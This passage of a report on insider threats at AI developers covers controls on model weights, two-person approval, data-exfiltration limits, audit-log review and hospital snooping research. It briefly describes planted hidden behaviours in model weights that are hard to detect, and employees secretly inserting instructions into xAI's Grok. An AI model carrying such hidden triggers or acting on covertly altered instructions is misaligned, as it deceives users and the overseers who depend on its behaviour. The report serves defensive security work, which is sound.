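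RAND would let at most 100 people use the sealed servers, 50 enter the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Its experts disagreed about these numbers more than about most things. Some said weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says better interfaces ease the conflict, which seems right, since a hundred people who can only send text pose less danger than ten who can copy the weights. Limiting the number of people with access still matters because an outsider could steal any of their accounts.

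Thiergart and colleagues go further and propose keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only code the developer has tested and digitally signed. Nobody could run commands interactively there, although a lot of research is done that way today. Experiments that don't need the weights would run elsewhere.

These controls don't prevent people from misusing the model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies Anthropic pays to label data had improperly obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was then restricted to selected users. They could use it for about two weeks without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and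 contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

attacksurfaceai describes an unauthorised group reaching Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began, which may be the same episode. Either way, the weights stayed where they belonged and people still used a model they had no permission to use. A developer can reduce that risk by giving each contractor a key that works only for the assigned model and task, and by keeping the filters on for everyone who doesn't need them off. It is not reassuring that the warning came from outside.

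### Two-person approval

Anthropic described its version of two-person approval in a May 2025 security report. An employee who needs access to model weights confirms their identity with a physical security key and justifies the request. A second person must then authorise it, and the permission expires automatically.

RAND calls for stricter controls when someone wants to copy a whole model, for example to set up a new data centre. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each occasion and fix the number of copies in advance. At least two people must also approve any update to security-sensitive code, and the software must have no option to force a change through without their approval.

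The rule stops both an employee acting alone and a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. It may be more dependable against the hacker, because the hacker has to deceive or compromise another person who has no reason to help.

#### The NSA after Snowden

In the best-known case, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a very large number of secret files in 2013. In response, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule to stop administrators from reaching the most sensitive material alone.

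Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had only partly carried out its post-Snowden reforms. It had not consistently secured its server rooms and equipment racks or meaningfully reduced the number of people with special privileges. The agency struggled to make these changes even after the worst leak in its history, so a software company should not assume that a new rule will be easy to carry out once it is announced.

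Thefts also continued. Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer, later admitted in court that he kept taking classified material home until 2015. The rule was aimed at administrators, so it didn't cover him. No public study shows whether it reduced theft among administrators.

#### When the second person just agrees

Requiring a second person's approval adds little protection if that person doesn't look at what they are approving. The best measurements again come from hospitals, where nurses check each other's work before giving a drug. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses on Australian children's wards give more than 5,000 doses. The nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required one, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. In nearly all the rest, the first nurse told the second what to expect. This kind of double check did not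 reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse.

The nurses were trying to catch honest mistakes and had good reason to want the check to work. An engineer approving a trusted colleague's tenth request of the week has less reason to be careful, and the colleague may be lying convincingly.

Still, the study suggests several fixes. The approver should see exactly which file the person wants and which project it is for, and form a view before reading the requester's explanation. The requester shouldn't be able to choose a friend as the approver. Most importantly, requests should be rare enough that someone can think about each one. The Norwegian hospitals' exceptions were impossible to review because there were thousands every day.

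Anthropic's 2025 report mentions having its model Claude help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, so that human reviewers can focus on risky ones. But this also makes the instructions given to Claude worth protecting. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, but has not published how many exceptions and bypasses there were.

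#### Collusion and delay

Two people can also agree to break the rule. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating who approves what, so that a dishonest pair can't count on being matched. They add that at least one approver of any operation on the weights should come from the most thoroughly vetted staff, and they recommend splitting cryptographic keys so that each person holds a part that is useless alone. For physical access to the machines at SL4, RAND calls for a further check even on a pair.

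Finding an accomplice is harder for some insiders than for others. An angry employee would have to find someone equally angry and risk being reported by anyone they approached. A foreign intelligence service can place or recruit two people who never need to discuss the plan with anyone else in the company.

Two-person approval also slows work. A researcher who needs approval once a month will hardly notice the rule, but one who needs it five times a day will either do less research or push colleagues to approve requests faster. RAND found that experts disagreed most about the measures that reduced productivity the most. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such close competition. Two-person approval is therefore best kept for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as copying a whole model or changing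 who has access. Good interfaces also reduce the need for approval by letting people do their daily work without touching the model file.

### Limiting how much data can leave

A limit on outbound transfer speed makes a model's weights slow to copy out because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte (TB). Transferring it would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes (MB) a second, or about 12 days at 1 MB a second.

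These times are too optimistic, because a thief may not need every byte. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with each number stored in half a byte, and that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size.

| Amount that has to leave | At 10 MB a second | At 1 MB a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
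|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, the full file | 28 hours | 12 days | 285 years |
| 500 GB, at half a byte per parameter | 14 hours | 6 days | 143 years |
| 100 GB, with RAND's safety margin | 3 hours | 28 hours | 29 years |

The delay gives the developer time to notice the transfer and cut the connection. A 28-hour transfer that starts on Friday evening will finish before staff return on Monday, unless an alarm alerts someone over the weekend. A twelve-day transfer spans at least one full working week, but the extra time doesn't help if nobody is monitoring. The limit protects the model almost by itself only at the speeds in the last column.

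A developer that limits how much each person can take out also needs to limit the total. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte of results a month, and that perhaps 50 accounts could have this allowance. One researcher would need about 83 years to take out 1 terabyte, but 50 accounts together would need 20 months, or two months with RAND's safety margin. One administrator who controls 50 accounts is a more plausible threat than 50 dishonest researchers.

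At SL4, RAND recommends building the limit into the hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more, so that nobody can raise it by editing a setting. It suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or around 1.6 kilobytes a second.

#### What has to leave anyway

Limiting how fast data can leave is difficult because a useful model produces a lot of legitimate output. At about four bytes for each word or piece of a word, a limit of 1 MB a second allows about 250,000 of these a second, which is plenty for a research team but too little for all the users of a popular chatbot. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" over such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different settings,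 since a cluster used only for research is much easier to limit than a public service.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that the method works only while weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest shrinking the outputs first, for example by sending only the model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning. Anything larger would have to travel on encrypted storage devices under guard. That could rule out training one model across several data centres, which requires constantly exchanging huge amounts of data, and so make the measure very expensive for a company that has just built those data centres.

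Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the limits on outbound data that the company introduced in May 2025 as preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower them "over time" until it would be very difficult to take weights out undetected. To set up the limits, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect problems whether or not the limits ever stop a theft.

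Outbound limits do almost nothing to protect small secrets. A user's conversation or the key idea behind a new training method fits in a few kilobytes, which can be sent in an instant at any speed in the table. The limits also don't stop someone who carries out a storage device or who works for a partner with its own copy of the model.

### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on the way to another machine. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

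A chip can contain a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't read. Before receiving anything secret, the chip sends a cryptographically signed statement identifying itself and the code it will run. If the statement matches what the developer approved, the model's weights can be unlocked inside the sealed area, and only the model's answers leave it. An administrator can still switch the machine off but sees only encrypted data in its memory.

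This protects against insiders who run the machines, including a cloud company's employees. Other controls handle these insiders badly. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with AI chips. Experts consulted for Gekker and colleagues' 2026 ranking put it fourth in importance among all AI security priorities and put a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights eighth.

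Current chips still lack some of the needed protections. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial designs don't claim to resist physical attacks. They also warn that several operations, each approved separately, might leak data in combination. Chipmakers need years to add such protections, so developers have to request them long before they need them.

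Even perfect hardware would run whatever code the developer had approved, so the sealed area would run a harmful program if an insider got it approved. Security therefore depends on who signs the code rather than who runs the machines, and two-person approval is again the main safeguard.

### What the developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail on its controls. In a 2025 report, it described two-person approval, limits on outbound data and a few other measures from a set of more than 100 new controls, and said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. It also required partners that run its models to have equivalent protections. The security standard behind these measures did not guarantee protection against insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems holding model weights.

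Anthropic's plans for isolated networks changed within months, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes of its main work processes under extreme security and was testing how much productivity would fall. It planned to start running models for use in isolated environments "in the near future", but had postponed the matching physical security.

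OpenAI said in 2024 that several people must approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights. It also said that the storage was closed off from the public internet and that its research systems could send data only to approved addresses. Restricting the addresses does not by itself limit how much data can be sent to an approved one.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research and lower levels for several less dangerous capabilities. These recommendations are for future models, so they don't show how current ones are protected. Google has separately described a check on its production systems that lets software run only after proper review. It introduced the check partly to reduce the risk from insiders.

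All three therefore describe some form of approval or review by a second person. None of them has published how often approvers refuse a request or whether a hired tester with an employee's account got weights out. Those results would be much better evidence of protection than the list of controls is.

### Unauthorised changes

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may not need its weights. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its written instructions included one to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

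On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early that morning. It promised measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. It also said it would publish the instructions and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

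By May xAI had a review rule, but one person could still get past it. A system that refuses to load unapproved instructions doesn't depend on everyone following a written policy. xAI has not shown outsiders how it enforces the new rule. Publishing the instructions is a useful extra check because anyone can spot a strange sentence, but only if the published version is the one that runs.

Review also can't protect users from a bad change that the company itself wants. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler, after an update that xAI did not describe as unauthorised.

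Instructions are short, readable and quick to restore. A developer can require two people for any edit but let anyone on duty restore the last approved version alone, since undoing a change is rarely dangerous. For changes to the software that controls access to weights, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours between proposal and approval at SL4, so that several people have a chance to see the change and object. The wait also prevents someone with two stolen accounts from proposing and approving a change in the middle of the night.

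#### Sabotaged training

Interference with training is much harder to detect. In October 2024, ByteDance gave its own account of one case. It said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, that its commercial models were unaffected, and that rumours of damage to more than 8,000 chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

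Training runs often crash or produce disappointing results for innocent reasons, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. The simplest defence is to apply least privilege to shared machines. An intern, for example, needs to start and stop their own experiments but doesn't need the ability to alter a colleague's.

A hidden behaviour is worse than a failed run, because the model appears to work. Reese and colleagues found that the traces in a large model's weights become too faint to detect, and that working backwards to find the trigger took a lot of computing. They also found that models pick up similar flaws by accident, such as linking cows with grass because most photographs of cows show a field. A developer that finds a strange behaviour may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone put it there.

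That makes good records of the training process more valuable than inspecting the finished model. At SL3, RAND asks developers to regularly compare the software that guards the weights with a protected reference copy, and notes that they could extend this method to the rest of the system. Under its roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for signs of manipulation by people or AI models.

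Anthropic now also digitally signs the text passing between its models and its internal systems. It has built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would expose a secretly swapped model. So far the signing has caught one rare, harmless fault. This shows that signing can detect small discrepancies, but it is weak evidence about sabotage.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would count both the theft of a covered model's weights and their deliberate malicious modification as critical safety incidents.

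### Shared code in the age of AI agents

The code around a model is usually much more open than the weights. Reuters examined this at OpenAI in a November 2026 story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. They also said staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders.

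OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not hold all of its code and contains no model weights or critical details of its models. Two people told Reuters that the company had recently begun to address its security problems, and one said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may well have restricted access to its most valuable secrets while leaving much useful material open to most engineers.

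The repository's size and complexity used to offer some protection, because a person looking for something valuable might have given up. An AI agent can keep searching through thousands of files, follow the links between them and explain in plain language how a system works. Each person can now find much more of what their permissions have always allowed them to see.

The same applies to internal documents. Prosecutors allege that the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device used the company's internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. At a minimum, a search tool for staff should return only documents that the person searching could already open, but this may still expose too much if permissions are broad.

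The usual controls on code were built to govern changes, so they don't stop insiders from reading it. Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that on GitHub, the most widely used service for storing code, a company can require a second person to approve an edit to a particular folder, but it can't hide that folder from someone with access to the rest of the repository. To keep people from reading sensitive code, the company has to move it to a separate repository.

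Splitting the code makes work harder for engineers and their agents, who do better when they can see how everything fits together. A developer could start by restricting the small part that would help a rival most, such as the training methods for its next model, and leave the ordinary product code shared. Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, also recommends giving each agent its own identity, the narrowest possible permissions and credentials that soon expire. An agent that runs with an employee's full access can read everything that employee can, whether or not the task requires it.

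## Finding improper access in audit logs

Even with good access limits, some employees can open users' conversations, so a developer needs its audit log to find out whether any of them are snooping. CareWeb, the patient record system at the University of Michigan's hospitals, kept a simple log. Each time someone opened a record, it stored the time, the employee's ID, the patient's ID and a code for the action, such as viewing lab results. An AI developer could log the same information, with the conversation's ID in place of the patient's.

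The number of entries makes improper access hard to find. CareWeb collected more than 4 million in a single week. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports about 1.8 million accesses on a workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Software there flags more than 30,000 of them as suspicious, still far more than the hospital's privacy staff can investigate.

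Investigating an access properly is slow. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes security officers making several phone calls, interviewing the employee's supervisor and checking records in separate systems to investigate a single access. The officers could rarely examine more than a few hundred accesses per review period.

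Hospitals have therefore often checked the log only when a patient complained or was famous. To search more widely, they need software that selects accesses for a person to check. The software can look for a suspicious relationship between employee and patient, set aside accesses with a recorded reason, or look for unusual behaviour.

### Rules about who looked at whom

Many hospitals check access logs using fixed rules about the relationship between employee and patient. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes a typical system at a hospital group in North Carolina. The system's software combines personnel data with activity reports from the record system and flags employees who open the record of a co-worker, relative, neighbour or well-known person.

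The rules check whether the employee and the patient share a surname or an address, work in the same department or live close together. On an average workday in 2017, 183 accesses at Vanderbilt matched on surname alone and 114 matched only because the two people lived within half a mile of each other. Another 32 matched on surname, address and distance together, usually because an employee opened the record of someone they live with.

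Hospitals adopted these rules with little evidence that they find snooping. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) tested them on 8 million accesses from one week in a large record system. Some flags came up more often than theory predicted. Five simple reasons related to ordinary clinical work explained 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses.

The unexpectedly high number of flags could mean that staff snoop on people they know. It could also mean that hospital employees and their families get treated at the hospital where the employees work, often by colleagues or neighbours who have a legitimate reason to open their records. The rules can't separate these explanations, because a personal tie gives someone a motive to snoop without making a work reason any less likely.

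Checking for the five reasons automatically lets a reviewer dismiss 16% to 43% of the flagged accesses without making a phone call, and a longer list of reasons would explain more. The remaining accesses match none of the five reasons, but that is far from showing that they were improper.

Rules that look for personal ties also miss some improper access. A surname rule flags two unrelated people called Smith but misses a sister who changed her name, and personnel files don't list an employee's ex-partners. Such rules may miss an employee who sells strangers' records.

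### Setting aside accesses with a recorded reason

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre of the University of Michigan tried to explain as many accesses as possible so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. They used explanation templates, which are database queries that link an access to a recorded reason for it.

A template has to trace an unbroken path from the patient's record, through the hospital's other data, back to the employee who opened it. If the patient had an appointment with Dr Lee and Dr Lee opened the record, the path runs from the patient to the appointment and from the appointment to Dr Lee. An appointment with some other doctor doesn't explain Dr Lee's access, because the path never reaches Dr Lee. In simplified form, the query is:

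```
SELECT log.entry_id, appointments.date
FROM log JOIN appointments
  ON  log.patient  = appointments.patient
  AND log.employee = appointments.doctor
```

The last two lines keep only log entries that match an appointment between the same patient and employee. A longer template could add a step, such as from the doctor to a nurse in the same department, which would explain why the nurse opened the record too.

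Nobody knows every legitimate reason for opening a record in a large hospital, so Fabbri and LeFevre also wrote software to find templates. It starts from the patient and adds one link at a time, dropping any path that explains less than 1% of the accesses. Adding links to a path can only reduce the number of accesses it explains, so no extension of a dropped path could reach 1%. The software produced fewer than 300 templates from six days of data, few enough for an administrator to read and approve.

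#### What the 94% includes

The Michigan log covered one week, in which 12,000 employees accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. The best-known result, that the templates explained over 94% of accesses, is correct but easy to misread.

Most accesses were repeats, in which an employee opened a record they had opened before. The templates counted the earlier access as an explanation for the later one. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first-time accesses. Hospitals book appointments under the doctor's name, so the data didn't directly link patients to the nurses and other staff who helped treat them.

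Fabbri and LeFevre filled the gap by inferring which employees worked together. Their software grouped employees who often opened the same patients' records, and the groups looked realistic. One consisted of cancer centre staff, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students training in psychiatry that week. An appointment with any member of a group could then explain another member's access to the patient's record. The researchers built the groups from the first six days and tested them on the seventh, which produced the 94% figure.

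If the other days were similar, up to 6% of the week's 4.5 million accesses, or about 270,000, remained unexplained. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 45,000 hours, a year's work for more than 20 people. Templates alone therefore leave too many accesses for a privacy office to review.

More data would help explain accesses. Appointments, visits and documents directly explained about 13% of first-time accesses on the seventh day, and adding laboratory, medication and radiology orders raised this to 34%. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) later added patients' diagnoses as another source of reasons. The unexplained accesses also clustered in a few departments, including anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. These departments' work left little trace in the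 data, so the remedy for their unexplained accesses is better record-keeping.

#### Why an explained access can still be improper

The most serious weakness is counting repeat accesses as explained. If an employee opens a neighbour's record without a reason, the first access may show up as unexplained, but the template counts every later one as explained. In the email-warning trial by Jiang and colleagues, most repeat violations among employees who got no warning involved the same patient as the first, so this template would hide them. A hospital can fix this by counting a repeat access as explained only if the first one was.

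Group explanations have a similar problem, because they show that an employee's team treated the patient but not that this employee needed the record. Even an appointment with the patient doesn't justify reading the whole file. A doctor who sees a colleague about a broken wrist has a recorded reason to open the colleague's file, and the log would look much the same if the doctor also read the old psychiatric notes in it.

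Fabbri and LeFevre tested whether their templates explained too many accesses by mixing the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. With the broad work groups, over 90% of the first-time accesses that the templates explained were real. The share fell to 66% when they added the laboratory, medication and radiology data, which explained more real accesses but also more fake ones.

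Random pairs are also an easy test because a randomly chosen employee and patient in a large hospital system almost never have any connection, whereas snoopers look up colleagues, relatives and neighbours. The experiment shows that the templates don't explain every access, but it doesn't show how often they would make actual snooping look legitimate.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

Statistical anomaly detection scores each access by how unusual or suspicious it looks. Unlike fixed rules, it can combine many weak signs, such as a non-clinical employee opening the record of a patient who hasn't visited recently.

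#### Real logs from Boston

Menon and colleagues tested this on data from two Boston hospitals, whose staff made 34.1 million accesses over six months in 2009. Security experts had labelled 1,504 of these, about one in eight as improper and the rest as proper. The researchers trained the software on these labels and then used it to score accesses outside the training data.

The method resembles how a film service infers hidden traits of viewers and films from past ratings, then uses them to predict how a viewer would rate a film they haven't watched. Menon and colleagues treated employees as the viewers, patients as the films and improper access as the rating. They also included facts about each access, such as whether the employee and patient shared a surname.

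The methods were compared by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen improper access a higher score than a randomly chosen proper one. Guessing would give an area of 0.5 and a perfect method 1. A standard statistical model reached 0.969, and the new method with all its parts reached 0.992. At a setting that caught nearly all the improper accesses, the new method raised less than a quarter as many false alarms as the standard model, even though the two areas were close.

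The labels make these scores look better than they should. The security officers had picked out suspicious employees and then labelled a sample of each one's accesses, so each employee's labelled accesses were either all improper or all proper. Software could have scored almost perfectly by memorizing which employees had the improper ones. Menon and colleagues noticed this and removed individual identities, leaving only broad groups of employees and patients. Even so, the officers had mostly labelled conspicuous cases, so the test can't show how well the method finds subtle ones. Improper accesses also made up one in eight of those tested, a far higher share than in a real log, and false alarms are a much bigger problem when improper accesses are rare.

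The hospital group's response to the software's flags is better evidence that the approach can find real misuse. The group investigated accesses that an earlier version had flagged and disciplined staff where the suspicion proved right. One employee faced dismissal, and others got warnings and retraining. The hospitals also ran an education campaign after learning that some staff didn't know the rules, such as the ban on opening relatives' records.

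The model showed that accesses to the records of patients who had been dead for more than a year were very likely to be improper, a finding any hospital could turn into a rule. Security officers valued this kind of insight more than the extra accuracy because they wanted help deciding where to spend their limited time.

#### Synthetic logs in recent work

Real logs with reliable labels are hard to get because hospitals rarely share them and labelling is slow. Many researchers therefore generate artificial logs, including in the newest work.

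*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. A network trained mostly on ordinary accesses rebuilds unusual ones less accurately, so a large error marks an access as suspicious. On entirely synthetic accesses, the method reached an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean that it found every anomaly and raised no false alarms.

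*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulated 500 sessions in which staff at several hospitals and clinics opened shared records, and inserted 99 suspicious ones. Simple rules found all 99 with only about 17 false alarms. Isolation Forest, a common method for finding data points that are easy to separate from the rest, raised fewer alerts but missed some suspicious sessions. This is mildly encouraging for rules, which are also much easier to explain to an accused employee. But a researcher who invents the suspicious sessions already knows what they look like, which gives rules an advantage they lack in a real hospital.

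Results on artificial logs also depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, the best precision (the share of alerts that are correct) was 0.655 in one set-up and 0.998 in another, where the software was trained to separate malicious from harmless behaviour. A hospital or AI developer choosing a product should give such numbers little weight and try the software on its own log, with its own investigators checking a sample of the alerts.

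### Choosing what to review when staff can guess

The list of alerts will usually be longer than the reviewers can handle, whichever method produces it. They can start with the most serious alerts and work down until time runs out, but staff may then learn which accesses never get checked.

Researchers have modeled log review as an "audit game" between a reviewer and an employee who may snoop. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), the reviewer first sets the chance of checking each access and the size of the punishment. The employee, knowing both, then chooses what to do. Assuming that employees know the policy is deliberately pessimistic, since a safeguard that works only while it stays secret may not work for long.

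Write p for the chance that the reviewer checks an access and x for the punishment. Let G be what the employee gains from snooping if nobody checks, and g the gain if somebody does. The employee can then expect to gain

p(g − x) + (1 − p)G

and has no reason to snoop when this is zero or less. In an invented example, suppose G is 10, g is 0 and x is 40. The expected gain reaches zero when p is 20%, so checking one access in five is enough. With a punishment of 80, about one in nine would do.

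Harsh punishment can substitute for some reviewing, but it also makes a workplace fearful and less productive. Blocki and colleagues therefore include this loss of productivity in their model, whether or not anyone snoops. The best policy balances the loss against the cost of more reviews. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extended the model to several reviewers who can each check only some kinds of access. An AI developer would have the same constraint if, for example, only its lawyers could see court orders.

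#### Predictable and random reviews

Yan and colleagues applied the idea to Vanderbilt's alerts. Their model sets a partly random order for reviewing different kinds of alert and caps the time spent on each. They compared it with simpler policies, using 28 workdays of real access data and simulated snoopers.

Reviewing every alert of the most serious kind before moving on to the next did very poorly. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 alerts a day, and there are 100 about colleagues' records and 300 about neighbours' records. If the reviewer checks only the colleague alerts, employees can look up their neighbours with no risk of review. Checking a random quarter of each kind means that either kind of snooping might be reviewed, and the reviewer can still check a larger share of the more serious kind.

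The model did better than all the simpler policies. In the simulation, the hospital could deter every snooper by checking about 90 of roughly 420 daily alerts. That number is not suitable for planning, because the researchers chose the gains and penalties and say real values would have to come from experts. The finding about predictability is more useful, since it depends much less on the exact values.

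#### Warning some people before they look

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a later version that adds a warning. An employee whose request looks suspicious may see a message that the hospital might investigate the access, and can then continue or stop. The software decides in real time whether to show the message and sets the probability of a later review.

The earlier invented numbers show why this can help. Deterring a snooper takes a 20% chance of review, but suppose the reviewers have time for only 10% of alerts. If they spread their reviews evenly, they deter nobody, because snooping still has an expected gain of 5. Suppose instead that the system shows the warning for a random half of the alerts, and the reviewers choose only from those. Each warned employee then faces a 20% chance of review and has no reason to continue, so the hospital prevents half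 of the attempts before anyone sees the record. The drawback is that an employee who sees no warning knows that nobody will check.

Honest employees see the warnings too, and some may turn away from a record they need. The model counts this as a loss for the hospital. In experiments with more than 10 million real accesses at Vanderbilt and 26,000 alerts, using warnings still gave the hospital better results than policies without them, based on values the researchers had assigned to each outcome. The experiments did not measure how real staff responded to the warnings.

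Audit games assume that snoopers weigh the risk of being caught, which a curious employee looking up an ex-partner probably doesn't do. These models better fit someone who sells records or plans to snoop for months. For other snoopers, random review is useful mainly because it occasionally checks accesses that no rule would have picked.

### An example for an AI developer

Suppose an AI developer's staff open 12,000 users' conversations in a week. The developer checks each log entry against its lists of abuse reports, support tickets, legal orders and approved studies.

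| Recorded reason | What has to match | Conversations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse report | The report covers this conversation and belongs to this investigator | 6,500 |
| Support ticket | The user asked for help, and this agent has the ticket | 3,900 |
| Legal order | The order covers this account, and the employee works on the case | 150 |
| Approved study | The study selected this conversation, and the employee is on its list of readers | 1,200 |
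| None found | | 250 |

The query for abuse reports might look like this:

```
SELECT log.entry_id, reports.case_number
FROM log JOIN reports
  ON  log.conversation = reports.conversation
  AND log.employee     = reports.assigned_to
  AND log.time BETWEEN reports.opened AND reports.closed
```

Each condition rules out a kind of weak reason. A report about one conversation doesn't explain why an investigator read forty others from the same account, and a case that closed in March doesn't explain an access in June. The developer should also ignore any report the employee filed. An earlier access never counts as a reason, although it did in the Michigan test.

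That leaves 250 conversations, or about 50 per working day. At ten minutes each, they would take one reviewer roughly a full week. Most would probably just lack paperwork, for example because an engineer fixed an urgent fault and forgot to record the ticket number. The reviewer should also check a random 1% of the explained conversations, about 120 a week, because an investigator with a real case number can also have a personal interest in the user.

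A developer that requires a case number before it displays a conversation can expect far fewer unexplained accesses than a hospital.

Relationship rules would be less useful at an AI developer than in a hospital, because a hospital knows its patients' surnames and addresses, while a chatbot account may come with only an email address. A developer could still flag accounts that belong to its own employees or to famous people. It could also flag every conversation that someone found by searching for a name or email address, which is how a Ring employee allegedly found a colleague's camera.

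The log has to cover engineers who read conversations directly from the database as well as staff who use the normal viewing tool. If direct queries don't create log entries, they won't appear among the 250, and the developer will misjudge how much unexplained reading goes on.

### Proving who did it

A log shows which account was used, but investigators still have to show who was using it. CMS, the US agency that runs the public health insurance programme Medicare, describes how investigators did this in *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*.

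The case concerned an employee who registered emergency patients for a Florida hospital company with 22 locations. The manager of two chiropractic clinics paid him to find people who had been in car accidents, so that the manager's staff could offer them treatment and lawyers. Between late 2009 and July 2011, someone using his login viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients. Colleagues in the same job normally opened about 12,100 records over that period.

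Counting the records each employee opened would have exposed the more than sixtyfold difference, but the hospital wasn't monitoring access. In July 2011 it fired the man for opening the record of a doctor who had been shot in a hospital car park, but it didn't check what else he had opened. His wife, who also worked there, then continued the scheme. The hospital didn't search the log thoroughly until a month later, when a nurse complained that a stranger had phoned about her daughter's accident and offered a lawyer.

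Showing that the access was improper was easier than showing who was responsible, because employees shared passwords and the system let one person log in on several computers at once. The hospital compared the log with payroll records and found that the improper access came from computers the man used, at times when he was at work.

His viewing pattern was further evidence. He repeatedly opened screens that each listed ten patients, leaving most within a second but staying longer on those that included a car accident patient. An FBI agent matched this pattern with payments, phone records and the dates when patients got calls. The man pleaded guilty and admitted illegally obtaining the records of more than 12,000 patients. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and the clinic manager to four years.

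An AI developer can avoid most of this investigation by requiring personal logins with physical security keys, which are harder to share than passwords. AI agents create a newer version of the same problem. If an agent opens conversations under an employee's name, the log should show that the agent did it and which instruction it was following. Otherwise, a guilty employee can blame the agent, and an innocent one may be unable to prove that the agent was at fault.

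#### Logs that administrators can change

All of this evidence is worthless if the person under investigation could have edited it, which is a particular risk with system administrators.

ONC's *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information* sets the US government's audit log requirements for certified patient record software. The software must log actions by default, and it must not be able to change, overwrite or delete the entries. It must also detect whether anyone has altered the log. If logging can be turned off, only a limited set of users may be able to do so.

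Software can detect changes to a log by adding a digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, which no longer matches the ones that follow. An administrator who can recalculate the whole chain could still hide a change, so the developer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a system the administrator can't control. It should also send a copy of the log there, because fingerprints can be used to detect that an entry was deleted but not to restore it.

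A requirement on the record software also doesn't constrain an administrator who can access the underlying files. A developer should investigate any gap in the log, or any period when someone turned logging off, as an incident, because the most damaging access could otherwise be the hardest to notice.

### How the NSA learned of its own cases

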